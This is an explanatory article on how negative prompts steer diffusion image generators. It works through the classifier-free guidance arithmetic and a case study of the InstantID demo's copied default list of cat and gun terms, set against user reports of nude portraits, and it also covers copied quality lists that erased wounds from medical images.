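# When negative prompts produce the sexual or gun images they were meant to prevent

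## How a negative prompt changes an image

A negative prompt is text that names what an image generator should keep out of a picture. The user usually types it into a separate box, and a typical one reads "ugly, blurry, extra limbs, watermark". People have used lists like this and got back pictures containing nudity or a gun, sometimes even when the list named the thing that appeared.

A negative prompt changes an image mostly through arithmetic. At each step, the generator makes one prediction from the main prompt and another from the negative prompt, then combines them with a fixed formula. It has no way to enforce the negative prompt as a ban, so the effect on the image can differ considerably from what the user intended.

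### From noise to picture

Much of the research on negative prompts uses Stable Diffusion or its successors. Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, is a diffusion model that anyone can download and modify. It generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps, commonly twenty to thirty. At each step, a neural network estimates which part of the current picture is noise, and a small program called a sampler removes some of that noise. The network works on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder turns into pixels. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so an experimenter can keep the seed, change only the negative prompt and compare the two images.

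The early steps set the layout and the late ones the detail. In *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (Golan, Nitzan and colleagues, 2025), a second model described the blurry intermediate pictures, and its answers reached about 90 percent agreement with the finished image within the first three to five of 28 steps. Stable Diffusion Art's tutorial *How to use negative prompts?* adds "ear" to the negative prompt so that hair will cover a woman's ears. At high emphasis, this changed the whole composition, but adding the word only in the second half of 20 steps covered the ears and kept the composition close to the original.

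The text encoder is the part of the generator that turns text into numbers the image model can use. It handles up to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. The main prompt and the negative prompt each go through it on "equal footing", according to Stable Diffusion Art's *How does negative prompt work?* The encoder does not mark the word "gun" as unwanted when it comes from the negative prompt. The word becomes negative only through a minus sign applied later, outside the network.

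Many installations also have a safety checker, a classifier that blocks the finished image if it looks NSFW ("not safe for work", here meaning nudity and sexual imagery). *DiffGuard* (2024) describes the version in diffusers, a widely used software library from Hugging Face. The checker converts the image into a vector using CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in the same space of numbers. It then measures how closely the vector's direction matches that of each of 17 stored vectors for sensitive concepts. If the similarity to any of them passes the threshold for that concept, the user gets a black image.

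The developers hid the filter's concepts to make it harder to reverse-engineer, according to natolambert in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a proposed addition to the model's documentation. Rando, Paleka and colleagues reverse-engineered it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* and found that it targets sexual content but ignores violence, so an image of a gun passes. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) describes the filter as suitable for warning users but does not use it for measurement, because it flagged too many harmless images. A black square is therefore only weak evidence that a negative prompt produced nudity. The filter runs after the last denoising step, so it doesn't affect what the model draws.

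### The guidance rule

The formula that combines the two predictions is called classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced it in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* to make pictures match their labels more clearly, not to exclude content, and they accepted less variety in exchange. During training, they replaced the labels of a random share of the examples with an empty marker, so one network learned to predict noise both with and without a label. During generation, the network makes both predictions at every step, and the formula pushes the result toward the prediction made with the label and away from the one made without it.

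For text-to-image models the undescribed case is simply an empty text, and at some point people noticed that they could put other words there. *VSF* (2025) credits the user community with the discovery, while Golan and colleagues trace it to the 2022 paper on Imagen, Google's image generator. Either way, the rule becomes:

combined = negative + w × (positive − negative)

Here "positive" is the noise prediction made with the main prompt, "negative" is the one made with the negative prompt, and w is the guidance scale, the number that sets how strongly guidance pushes. Multiplying out gives the same rule in a more revealing form:

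combined = w × positive − (w − 1) × negative

Each prediction is a long list of numbers covering the whole compressed picture, but one number is enough to show the calculation. Suppose the positive prediction is 0.2, the negative is 0.5, and w is 7.5, the default in *Guiders*, Hugging Face's library documentation of such methods. The difference is −0.3. Multiplying it by 7.5 gives −2.25, and adding back 0.5 gives −1.75. The second form gives the same result, 1.5 − 3.25 = −1.75. This is well outside the range between 0.2 and 0.5, so neither text alone would have produced it.

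With w = 1 the result is 0.2, exactly the positive prediction. The negative prompt drops out, and the user could type anything at all into the box. (Scales are not always comparable between programs. Ho and Salimans write the formula so that their w is one lower than the w used here, and Hugging Face supports both conventions, with a typical range of 1 to 20 for its setting.)

A negative prompt replaces the empty text used in ordinary guidance, rather than adding a prohibition on top of it. The model's prediction for the unwanted picture therefore becomes the reference point, in place of a neutral one. Suppose the empty text would have given a prediction of 0.3. Without a negative prompt, the combined value is 0.3 + 7.5 × (0.2 − 0.3), or −0.45. With the negative prompt, it is −1.75. Stable Diffusion Art calls this "hijacking the unconditional sampling", and the code matches that description.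 In the documentation of AUTOMATIC1111, a popular interface for Stable Diffusion, one line encodes the negative prompt and the next passes the result to the sampler as "unconditional_conditioning". The page *negative prompt* is a Chinese-language copy of that documentation.

The rule subtracts the negative prompt's prediction whether or not the excluded thing is in the picture. If the negative prompt is "gun", the network predicts the noise as though "gun" described the picture, and the rule subtracts that prediction, multiplied by 6.5 when w is 7.5. This happens even on the first step, when the picture is only static. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* that the predictions for the positive and negative prompts are combined only at the subtraction, so neither affects the other within a step.

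The popular picture of how a negative prompt works is therefore somewhat misleading. Stable Diffusion Art draws the set of all images of men with the mustached men cut out, as if the negative prompt removed a region and left the rest alone. The site's own examples do not quite fit this drawing. Excluding "people" from a painting of Paris in the rain removed all but one person, and removing the last one required raising the emphasis on the word by 30 percent. The street scene also changed a little. These results are what we would expect if the negative prompt pushed the image in some direction rather than cutting out a region.

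The algebra also means that a negative prompt pushes the image away less when it calls for something similar to the positive prompt. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) shows that the distance between the combined prediction and the negative one equals the guidance scale times the gap between the positive and negative predictions. If both predictions are 0.5, the combined value is 0.5 at any guidance scale, which is the prediction for the picture the user wanted to avoid.

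In practice, the main and negative prompts more often overlap in part than match exactly. *LookingGlass* (2025), a paper on images that change their content when viewed differently, gives the example of "a cat" as the main prompt and "a dog" as the negative one. Both animals have fur, and this shared feature can spoil the result. *LookingGlass* tested subtracting the main prompt from the negative prompt beforehand, leaving only the difference. This kept shared styles intact but did not noticeably improve the pictures.

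### Three ways to exclude something

People usually exclude something from an image by entering it in the separate negative field, which uses the rule above. Two other methods have similar names but work differently.

One is a negative weight. Here the empty text keeps its place as the reference point, and the user reverses the sign of the guidance. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) derives the rule in this way, which in the notation used here is:

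combined = empty − w × (excluded − empty)

With the earlier numbers (0.3 for the empty text and 0.5 for the excluded text), the result is 0.3 − 7.5 × 0.2, or −1.2. The formula includes no main prompt, so the model moves away from one description without moving toward another, and the excluded text gives little indication of what image will result.

The word "weight" is used in more than one sense. *Civiverse* (De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024), a study of several million shared images and their prompts, describes ordinary negative prompts as working through negative weights, and the multiplied-out rule does contain one, −(w − 1). Emphasis weights such as "(people:1.3)" instead make a word count for more within the prompt that contains it. In a negative prompt, a larger positive emphasis weight therefore pushes the image more strongly away from that word.

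The remaining method is to write "no guns" or "without a mustache" in the main prompt. "Guns" then goes into the positive prediction with everything else instead of being subtracted, so the exclusion depends on the model understanding "no", which it often does poorly. In a test on the website Stable Diffusion Art, prompting Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a man without a mustache made the mustaches more prominent. Moving "mustache" to the negative prompt produced clean-shaven men.

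Users mix these methods up. *Prompting AI Art* (2023) reports a study in which 19 of 50 participants used negative terms, 39 in total. One participant entered "remove watermark" as a negative term, even though the researchers had explained negative terms. The model steers the image away from whatever it associates with those words and does not treat them as a command. Another participant put a monarch butterfly in both the prompt and the negative term, and got a worse image than the prompt alone produced.

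### Four outcomes

An exclusion can fail by having no effect. This always happens at a guidance scale of 1, but the same exclusions may also stop working when only the starting noise, set by the seed, changes. Golan and colleagues, whose goal was to create strange new objects and not to make images safer, built up a list of exclusions during each run, adding "cat", for example, when a cat began to form. With their best-scoring setup, GPT-4o could not identify the type of object in 40 percent of the pictures. When they reused a finished list with a different seed, the figure fell to 6.5 percent, the same as with no exclusions. Part of that drop may come from applying the whole list from the first step instead of word by word, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the seed, but it does suggest that a list that worked once may not work again.

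Inversion is a failure in which excluding something makes it appear, or appear more often. Ban and colleagues deliberately produced it by applying a negative prompt only in the early steps. Establishing inversion requires comparing the image with one made from the same seed without the exclusion, or counting how often the excluded thing appears across many images. A single picture of a gun, made with "gun" in the negative prompt, is equally consistent with the negative prompt having no effect.

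In leakage, the model processes the exclusion words as ordinary content and draws what they name, as with the prominent mustaches. Inversion can leave the same object in the picture, but there the subtraction itself creates it, so the two problems need different remedies. Moving a word out of the main prompt may fix leakage, but it does nothing about an object that the subtraction created.

Displacement means that suppressing one thing makes a different unwanted thing more likely, for example if excluding "wrinkled clothes" produced bare skin. This is plausible because the rule always pushes the image toward some other kind of picture, which the user has not chosen. Stable Diffusion Art describes what may be a mild case, in which a popular list of negative terms seemed to change a picture's style. The author suspected "blurry", "blurred", "grainy" and "draft", since some styles look like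 that, and deleting them brought the picture closer to the original style.

### Why people copy negative prompts

That popular list has 18 entries, most of them about badly drawn hands, feet and faces, extra limbs, blur and watermarks. Stable Diffusion Art describes it as "floating around on the internet" and develops a longer "universal" version from it. The author tried the longer version on one photograph, one anime picture and one oil painting, and was pleased with all three. He had found that two or three negative words clearly improved images from version 2.1 of Stable Diffusion, but that the benefit for version 1.5 was doubtful.

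*Optimizing Negative Prompts for Enhanced Aesthetics and Fidelity in Text-To-Image Generation* (Ogezi and Shi, 2024) contains a clear example of copying. Ogezi and Shi collected 256,224 prompt samples from the image site Playground AI, and one of their examples is a prompt for a small elven cottage in a wood with a brook. The prompt mentions no people, but its negative prompt is the same 18-entry list, word for word, including the entry for poorly drawn feet.

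People who paste in a negative prompt and see a nicer picture are probably seeing a real improvement. Ogezi and Shi generated images for a set of posts, with and without the negative prompts that the users had written or pasted. The negative prompts raised a standard measure of image quality and variety from 5.58 to 6.82, and human judges ranked the images made with them higher. Those images matched their prompts slightly less well. The test somewhat favors negative prompts because it used posts with at least 20 likes.

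By 2024, the vocabulary of negative prompts had largely settled. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues analyzed 5.7 million distinct negative prompts from CivitAI, a site for sharing models and images, and found that the most frequent entries were "bad anatomy", "watermark", "worst quality" and "blurry", with "ugly" in eighth place. These shared words suggest that users draw on a common stock, though they do not prove that each user copied them. Developers also add to this stock. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) criticizes model developers for encouraging the practice and points to a file of negative prompts in the public code repository of one model, F-Lite. A tool can also supply a default negative prompt that applies unless the user changes it, so the user may never have read the words that shape the picture.

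## InstantID: a portrait tool whose default negative prompt listed cats and guns

InstantID makes new portraits of a person from a single photo of their face. InstantX, an independent research team, released it in January 2024 with a public demo on Hugging Face. The demo's default negative prompt listed "deformed cat", "anthropomorphic cat", "pet collar", "gun" and "weapon", along with the usual terms about blur and watermarks.

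Within days of the launch, InstantX accepted a Hugging Face employee's proposal to add terms for nudity and revealing clothes to the default negative prompt. In March, users complained that the demo had made them naked. There is little evidence that the carelessly copied list caused this. The nudity terms were gone from the default before the complaints arrived, and nobody seems to have published a test of what the cat and gun terms did to a portrait.

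### How the demo makes a portrait

OpenVINO's *InstantID*, a tutorial for running the method, describes three parts. The first is an "ID embedding", a list of numbers that describes the face. The second is an adapter that lets the image model use a picture as a prompt alongside the text. The third is a network called IdentityNet, which supplies finer facial detail and information about position. The sample code in Hugging Face's *InstantID Model Card* attaches these parts to Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to the original Stable Diffusion. The demo used YamerMIX_v8, a community model of the same type.

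A photo of a face gives the model little information about clothes. The prompt box started out empty, with a hint that a simple prompt was enough, so the model often had to invent most of the body and the clothes. The launch-week code, which survives in a copy on Hugging Face, also ran without a safety checker, so nothing blocked nude images if the model generated them.

The negative prompt was in a closed panel labeled "Advanced Options". The default guidance scale was 5, so at each step the rule subtracted the negative prompt's prediction multiplied by 4. Users could also pick a style such as "Watercolor" or "Neon" from a menu. Each style had its own main prompt and negative prompt, and the code put the style's negative prompt before whatever was in the negative prompt box.

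### The list, term by term

The default negative prompt had 26 entries. Many of them make sense for an illustration of a cat, and some are hard to explain otherwise. The table below lists their effects on a portrait, which are guesses based on the guidance rule and the words' usual meanings.

| Terms | Likely purpose in a cat picture | Possible effect on a human portrait |
|---|---|---|
| lowres, low quality, worst quality, text, watermark | A clean picture | The same |
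| frame | No border around the picture | Perhaps fewer glasses, which also have frames |
| deformed (twice), ugly, deformed eyes | Fewer drawing errors | A more conventional face, perhaps a worse likeness |
| blur, out of focus, blurry | Sharp fur | A sharper background than most portrait photos have |
| deformed cat | A cat with the right number of legs | No obvious use |
| anthropomorphic cat | An ordinary cat, not one standing upright in clothes | Perhaps a push away from upright, clothed figures |
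| pet collar | A bare neck | Perhaps fewer shirt collars and necklaces |
| photo, 3d, monochrome | A flat, colored illustration | A painted look, even for a user who wants a photo |
| gun, weapon | No props | A push away from armed people, and perhaps from uniforms |
| drones, drone, buildings in background | An empty sky and a plain setting | No city behind the person |
| blue, green | A particular palette | Different clothes, eyes or scenery |

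Of the original terms, "pet collar" and "anthropomorphic cat" have the most plausible connection to bare skin. In pictures of people, a collar is usually part of a shirt. If the text encoder's representation of "pet collar" includes some of that meaning, subtracting the prediction could favor an open neckline. An anthropomorphic cat often wears clothes, so moving away from one might also reduce clothing. Either effect would be displacement, but an open neckline is still far from a nude.

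The connection to guns is even weaker. Since "gun" was in the negative prompt, a gun in the picture would require something like inversion. The two words probably had little effect on a portrait that was unlikely to include a weapon anyway.

### Where the list probably came from

The developers probably reused an existing list, although no earlier source is known. "Deformed cat" only helps someone who wants a picture of a cat, and the demo stopped with an error if it could not find a face in the uploaded photo. The developers may have taken the list from someone else's project or from an earlier picture of their own.

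The styles offer more evidence of pasting. The *style template* file in a Hugging Face copy of the demo has the same cat-and-gun list in six styles: Film Noir, Neon, Jungle, Mars, Vibrant Color and Snow. In several of them, the negative prompt contradicts the main one. Neon's main prompt includes "buildings in the backdrop" and blue, but its negative prompt excludes both. Film Noir both includes and excludes monochrome, as Snow does with "3d". Jungle's negative prompt excludes green. Someone writing a negative prompt for each style would be unlikely to choose these words.

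The list in the styles contains "photo" twice, but the default box has it only once, so somebody probably edited the list without removing the cats. The negative prompt for one of the demo's five example portraits ends with "green" cut off to "gree". The model card uses a different negative prompt, with no cats or guns, but it contains nearly the same run of terms twice in a row. These mistakes suggest that nobody was reading the lists closely, though they don't prove that the lists were borrowed.

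The styles also affected users who did look at the negative prompt. With Neon selected, the model received the cat-and-gun list twice if the user left the default in place, and still received it once if the user emptied the box.

### Ten terms for nudity, and their disappearance

In *add to negative prompt*, linoyts proposed adding ten terms to the default: "nudity", "naked", "bikini", "skimpy", "scanty", "bare skin", "lingerie", "swimsuit", "exposed" and "see-through". They went into the middle of the list, directly after "deformed cat, deformed", and the cat and gun terms stayed. Hugging Face's *InstantID Commit History* lists the merge on January 24, 2024, five days after the first files were added.

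linoyts gave no reason for the proposal beyond its title, but had probably seen nude or nearly nude portraits, or expected them. That doesn't mean linoyts blamed the existing list, since adding words to a negative prompt makes sense only if you expect negative prompts to reduce nudity.

It is unclear whether these ten words would have reduced the problem. Steering an image away from "bikini", "lingerie" and "swimsuit" could put the person in a coat or leave them undressed. "Naked" and "bare skin" should push toward the coat, but the rule combines all the terms into one prediction, and nobody has reported how the mixture behaves. The change also applied only to the default box, while the styles and the example portraits kept their old lists.

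The amendment lasted about a week. On February 1 the developers rewrote much of the demo, adding a fast mode and more control over poses. A copy of that version on Hugging Face has the original default again, with cats and guns but without the ten nudity terms. The log includes no reason for the removal. It may have been an accident, if the developers wrote the new version from a file that predated the amendment. Hugging Face's *InstantID / app.py*, the history of the demo's main file, does not list the amendment, but this is only weak evidence for an accident because the same history omits at least one other change whose lines survived.

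On February 6, the main file received its last update before the complaints. In a copy of that version on Hugging Face, the line-by-line change history shows no lines from the amendment, and the cat-and-gun list is still in the negative prompt for every example portrait.

### The complaints about nudity

On March 4, 2024, a user named pConst started a thread titled "It makes me naked sometimes" on the demo's discussion page and asked why this happened. The title originally said "all the time" instead of "sometimes". A second user replied on March 27 that the same thing kept happening to them. No reply from a developer is visible in the thread. Hugging Face's list of discussions includes another from about the same month, titled "It Generated a Naked version of me with my private parts...". Other titles in the list concern double heads, odd poses and fuzzy faces, but none mentions a gun or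 any other weapon.

Three users reported nudity, and there is no known report of an armed portrait. The reports are credible evidence that the demo sometimes produced nudes, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the number of portraits without nudity is unknown. pConst's post also leaves out the prompt, the style and the seed. The demo chose a new seed for each picture unless the user turned this off, so nobody could reproduce the image from the post. The strength of the negative prompt is also uncertain, because in fast mode the default guidance scale fell from 5 to 1.5, which reduces the multiplier on the negative prediction from 4 to 0.5.

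The dates count against the explanation that the word "naked" in the default negative prompt backfired and caused naked portraits. The word was in the default for a week, and the dated complaints came more than a month after it was removed. Users could still have typed such words themselves.

That leaves two explanations: the original list might have displaced clothes, or the negative prompt might have had little to do with the nudity. The second seems more likely. *Safe Latent Diffusion* found that Stable Diffusion can produce inappropriate images from prompts that never mention such content, and a community model like YamerMIX may be more or less prone to this than the original. The developers of Hugging Face's *IP-Adapter-FaceID Plus demo*, a similar tool that generates pictures from a user's face, treated nudity as a problem with the model. The demo's notice describes extra features to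 counter the model's "implicit bias" and to prevent naked or semi-naked images of people.

The main prompt may have played a part too. On February 6 the developers made "Spring Festival" the default style, and its prompt asks for "white skin" and for a person "wearing a blue cloth". One of the example portraits combined this style with the cat-and-gun list, which excludes "blue". The negative prompt therefore worked against the color of the only garment in the main prompt, but not against the words about skin. This might not matter, but it is at least as plausible an explanation as "pet collar".

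### Copies of the demo

Hugging Face lets anyone duplicate a demo, and the copy does not automatically follow later changes to the original. Some copies therefore kept the nudity terms that were later removed from the official demo. One copy on Hugging Face stopped at the January 24 version. Hugging Face's *InstantID2 Commit History* shows that *InstantID2*, by the user cocktailpeanut, branched off the same day, right after the merge.

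A user called 6Morpheus6 noticed the doubled list and, in about autumn 2024, submitted a change titled "Fixed negative prompt duplication", which appears in Hugging Face's *InstantID2*. It reduced the file of styles from 4.84 to 3.29 kilobytes. The difference is roughly five or six times the length of the cat-and-gun list, so the fix probably removed most of the list from the six styles and left the user's box to supply it. Hugging Face's *InstantID / style_template.py* (2024), the styles file in the official demo, records no change to the styles after February 6, 2024.

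Other copies use the list with new models, a practice that has also caused trouble with medical images. One on Hugging Face offers nearly 70 base models and keeps the list in its example portraits. The commercial service Wiro edited the list for its 2025 *instant-id*, keeping "deformed cat", "anthropomorphic cat" and "drones" in the sample negative prompt and adding "mutated arms" and "nsfw". One of its example portraits has "a warrior wielding a sword" in the prompt and "weapon" in the negative prompt.

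The sample negative prompt for *zsxkib/instant-id*, a version hosted on Replicate with 1.1 million runs, leaves out cats and guns. Replicate also runs a safety checker by default, so a lack of complaints there would be weak evidence of what the model draws.

### A test that would settle the question

The simplest way to find out what the list did is to generate the same portraits with and without it. The demo's code is public and lets the user fix the seed, so this would take some computing time but no new methods. The experimenter would keep the seed, face photo, prompt, guidance scale and number of steps constant, and change only the negative prompt. They would also choose "(No style)", which adds no words of its own. The six affected styles add the cat-and-gun list even when the negative prompt box is empty, so both sets of portraits would be made with it. The code prints the final negative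 prompt for each picture, so the experimenter can easily check whether the list was used.

Five versions of the negative prompt would be enough:

- an empty one
- the quality terms alone
- the original default
- the original default without the cat, collar and weapon terms
- the amended default with the ten nudity terms

Raters who don't know which version produced each picture would then mark nudity and weapons. If the original default produced more nudes than the version without the cat, collar and weapon terms, some of those terms would be the cause, and removing them one at a time would show which. If the amended default produced more nudes than the original, the nudity terms would have backfired. If all five versions produced about the same number, the cause would probably be the base model or the main prompt, and repeating the test with the standard Stable Diffusion XL model would help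 show which.

The test may need many seeds, because pConst's "sometimes" could mean a low rate. Suppose 2 percent of portraits are nude without the list and 4 percent with it. A hundred seeds would give about two nudes without the list and four with it, which could easily be chance. A thousand would give about 20 and 40, a clearer difference. Because each pair of pictures starts from the same noise, the experimenter could also look at the portraits in which the clothes disappeared only when the list was present.

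## Copied quality lists on new subjects and new models

InstantID's list stood out because it mentioned cats and drones, but a copied list can also cause trouble when every word in it is ordinary. In *The negative prompt that erased the wound*, an essay online by September 2026, a developer describes asking for pictures of wounds and getting ones that showed hardly any wound. He blamed "deformed" and "ugly", which were in negative prompts he had copied without reading.

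### The missing wounds

The developer was designing a tool for clinicians who document wounds, and he needed pictures to plan the layout. He asked for a venous leg ulcer, a diabetic foot and a pressure injury. The results looked like product photographs, with clean backdrops, retouched skin and something vague where the wound should have been. At first he assumed the models had learned not to draw wounds. Then he found in his own settings that all three models had a default negative prompt containing "deformed", and one also had "ugly".

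These words make sense for portraits, because image models often draw hands badly. But a wound is an abnormality of the body, so subtracting the prediction for "deformed" can weaken the wound that the main prompt describes. "A cat" and "a dog" overlap similarly in *LookingGlass* because both have fur, but here the shared feature is the subject of the picture.

He added a "Clinical mode" with a different negative prompt and compared it with the old list on one prompt, a venous leg ulcer. The old list produced a dissection specimen in dramatic light, with airbrushed skin. Clinical mode produced a patient on white linen with ward equipment in the background, and the skin around the ulcer was stained brown and mottled, as it should be.

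This is one developer's own account, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the list, because clinical mode also adds words to the main prompt. These include "clinical photograph" and "even diffuse lighting", which probably account for the ward and the softer light. The essay doesn't name the models or give the seeds or the number of pictures. Oddly, the old list produced a dissection specimen even though it supposedly suppressed abnormal anatomy.

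Part of his explanation also conflicts with the guidance rule. He lists "smooth skin" and "dramatic lighting" among the default exclusions and blames them for smooth skin and a product-shot look, but subtracting those words should push images away from both. Perhaps the words were in the main prompt, or something else made the skin smooth.

The wounds were still unconvincing after the fix. Dead tissue looked like glossy yellow goo, and in one picture the same yellow was smeared across the toenails. He then trained a model add-on on 188 hand-picked images, but it made every wound enormous. He thinks the models have seen too little clinical photography, and that public image libraries mostly contain severe wounds. If so, the models might have drawn poor wounds even with an empty negative prompt. The word "deformed" is a plausible cause of the missing wounds, but probably not the only one.

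### Replacing the list instead of adding to it

Clinical mode replaces the old negative prompt. If the developer had added his new terms to the old list, "deformed" would have stayed in it and the model would have kept steering away from deformity. Extra terms may weaken an old one, but they don't cancel it. The InstantID developers accepted this kind of addition when they put nudity terms into a list that still included cats and guns.

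In the main prompt, however, the developer kept each model's usual opening words and put the clinical ones after them, because some models produce very poor images without their standard quality terms.

His first attempt at the change had no effect because the program had already assembled the prompt by the time his code altered it. No error message appeared, so anyone comparing two lists should check the final text that reaches the model.

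He also tried writing "no exposed bone" in the main prompt and got a full dissection with exposed bone, because the model responded to the noun, not the "no". The phrase "full-thickness loss with visible subcutaneous fat", though accurate, produced a textbook cutaway, which he attributes to the diagrams that usually accompany such phrases.

### What else a word affects

The same problem could arise with nudity and guns. A word in a negative prompt affects everything the model associates with it, whatever the list's author meant. This is sometimes useful. Stable Diffusion Art, for example, added "windy" to a negative prompt to make a woman's floating hair hang down.

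The site's "universal" list changed both a car and a weapon, though none of its terms mentions either. In an oil painting of a man beside a red Tesla, adding the list turned a battered car with a flat tire into a shiny new one. In an anime picture of a girl with a ninja sword, it straightened the sword, which the author thought looked "more dangerous". The main prompt included the sword, so this was not an unwanted weapon, but the result suggests that a list meant to fix anatomy can also make a weapon more convincing.

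Some copied lists also contain words for clothes. *playground negative prompts* (hlky, 2024) is a dataset of about 3 million distinct negative prompts from Playground AI, with the number of people who used each one. A list with nine users excludes "t-shirt", "shirt" and "naked". Another, with two users, includes "clothes" among many terms for eyes, hands and faces. Someone who pastes either list to avoid extra fingers also pushes the picture away from clothing. That could produce bare skin by displacement, but the dataset has no images to confirm it.

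There is good evidence that people pasted such lists without reading them closely. One list, used by 11 people, excludes "weapons" and "NSFW" and ends with "Copy Prompt Remix Edit". Those words are almost certainly button labels that somebody copied from a web page along with the list, and 11 people are very unlikely to have typed them independently.

People exclude words for sexual anatomy for different reasons. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues found many terms for genitals, breasts and buttocks in CivitAI's negative prompts, along with related entries that use words like "missing", "double" and "misaligned". One user may want no nudity, while another wants nudity with correct anatomy. A Playground list excludes both "huge breasts" and "missing breasts". Neither user's intention is an input to the guidance rule, and someone else who pastes the list may have neither in mind.

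Quality words don't necessarily push images toward nudity. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, 60 people rated 1,200 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite. The researchers report higher NSFW ratings for prompts with unflattering traits, such as a hooked nose or large ears. If models associate ugliness with nudity, excluding "ugly" might even make nudity less likely. But these traits were in the main prompts, and the study used no exclusion lists, so it can't show whether this happens.

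### The same words in a different model

A list can also stop working when the subject stays the same but the model changes. Stable Diffusion Art tested the negative words "ugly", "deformed" and "disfigured" on versions 1.5 and 2.1 of Stable Diffusion, with a main prompt for a young woman sitting outside a restaurant. Only the images from version 2.1 clearly improved. The author thought it was as if version 1.5 did not understand the words.

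He judged a handful of pictures by eye, and a larger test makes the contrast less sharp. In *ReNeg*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a combination of commonly recommended negative terms with version 1.5 on 3,200 benchmark prompts. A score that predicts which images people will prefer rose from 25.62 to 27.01 for photographs, with similar gains for paintings, concept art and animation. On a second benchmark, a score for visual appeal rose only from 5.23 to 5.26. So the older model did respond to such lists, but perhaps too weakly for someone to notice in a few pictures.

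Stability AI, the company behind these versions, had changed two things that might explain the difference. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes a new text encoder, OpenCLIP, and training data filtered to remove adult content. Stable Diffusion Art offers a conjecture about each:

- OpenAI may have trained the old encoder on carefully chosen pictures, so that "woman" already meant something like "beautiful woman". The new encoder would then need more help from the negative prompt.
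- Sexual images may also tend to be attractive ones, so removing them could have left a larger share of ugly pictures in the training data.

Nobody seems to have tested either conjecture by changing one factor and keeping the other fixed. The filter certainly affected pictures of people. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), it removed many people from the data along with the adult content, and the company loosened it for 2.1. The company also reported that negative prompts worked even better in 2.1 than in 2.0, which is slight evidence against the filter as the main cause, because a looser filter should have made negative prompts less necessary.

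Some evidence suggests that the text encoder matters. Li and colleagues also used machine learning to find a better negative prompt, made of numbers instead of words. They found one using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and reused it in other models because they expected it to work in any model with the same text encoder. It improved most of those models' scores. Their handwritten list was less reliable. It raised the aesthetic score of one video model, ZeroScope, from 49.9 to 53.1, but lowered that of another, VideoCrafter2, from 58.0 to 57.8.

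Even within one model, no single list is best for every picture. Li and colleagues note that excluding "cartoonish" makes sense for a photograph but not for a cartoon. Desai and Vasconcelos (2024) argue in *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling* that the opposite of a prompt is also different for a model than for a person. They had Stable Diffusion generate a picture as unlike the main prompt as possible, then used a description of that picture as the negative prompt. For a woman in a black dress on a red carpet, the model generated a white house with a garage and a lawn. Excluding the house improved the picture of the woman, although few people would have thought to do so.

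Their experiments favored this method over general-purpose lists. But when Li and colleagues reproduced it, it scored lower than the handwritten list on predicted preference for photographs (25.49 against 27.01), though higher on another preference measure. *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) also found that searching for a better negative prompt helped more than searching for a better main prompt. The paper conjectures that models are more sensitive to changes in the negative prompt because it normally starts out empty. If so, pasting a long list there has a larger effect than it appears to.

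With Stable Diffusion 3, released in 2024, the advice was to stop using negative prompts. In *How to get the best results from Stable Diffusion 3*, fofr (2024) explains that they change the picture without removing the unwanted elements, much like changing the seed. A user who excludes nudity and gets a clothed figure may credit the list when the result was luck. fofr says the developers did not train the model with negative prompts. That can't be the whole reason, because the original guidance method did not involve such training either.

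### NovelAI's presets

NovelAI, a subscription service known for anime images, has separate lists for its different models and prints them in full in *Undesired Content*, the manual page for its negative prompts. Most models have a "Heavy" and a "Light" preset, and some have a "Human Focus" or "Furry Focus" preset for particular subjects (furry art shows animals with human traits). The recommended presets are on by default, but users can choose another or turn them off.

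For the full version of V4.5, the Human Focus preset is the Heavy list plus "bad anatomy" and three terms about eyes, while the Furry Focus preset is almost entirely different. "Deformed" appears in only one preset, for the original furry model. None of the lists mentions guns or nudity. The closest term is "gigantic breasts", in the Heavy preset for V4 Curated.

This arrangement handles the transfer problem better than one universal list, but users still need to read the list, because adding their own terms to a preset leaves the preset's words in place, as in the wound case. NovelAI reports that the presets improve quality but gives no measurements. It also recommends adding "tattoo" to the negative prompt if "freckles" produces strange marks on the skin, which may remove the marks and keep the freckles.

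Some words in these lists probably work because they match labels in NovelAI's training data. *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, an unsigned user guide, says that "@_@" is a tag on Danbooru, an anime image site, and that excluding it improves the eyes. The guide suggests that NovelAI also added its own quality labels to the captions, probably based on Danbooru's user scores. A model trained on other captions may not have learned these labels.

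People copied the words anyway. One of NovelAI's oldest presets appears almost unchanged inside a much longer Playground list with 121 users, where "worst quality" has become "worstquality". The preset is probably the source, though both could come from an earlier list.

### The caption-clutter explanation

A Reddit comment also explains the lists through captions, but focuses on accidental labels. In *SD, negative prompting, and SEO pollution*, Ok_Entreprenuer_5833 (2022) argues that marketers attach popular search terms to unrelated pictures so that more people will find them. Stable Diffusion then learns from these misleading captions, and excluding the popular words removes some of the confusion. On this theory, even adding "pizza" to the negative prompt could improve a picture that has nothing to do with food.

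The main example is "mutant", a negative prompt that the author believes improves faces because of the film *New Mutants*. The film's poster shows a cluster of heads, and many people searched for one of its stars, Maisie Williams, in 2019. Marketers supposedly added her name and the film's title to many harmless images. Excluding "mutant" would keep the poster's extra heads out of other pictures.

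The commenter offers no evidence for this chain of events, did not count captions or compare "mutant" with "New Mutants", and admits to being unable to code. A simpler explanation is that the model associates "mutant" with misshapen bodies, whatever the film's poster looks like. The commenter also describes the exclusion as removing bad data, but a negative prompt does not change the trained model.

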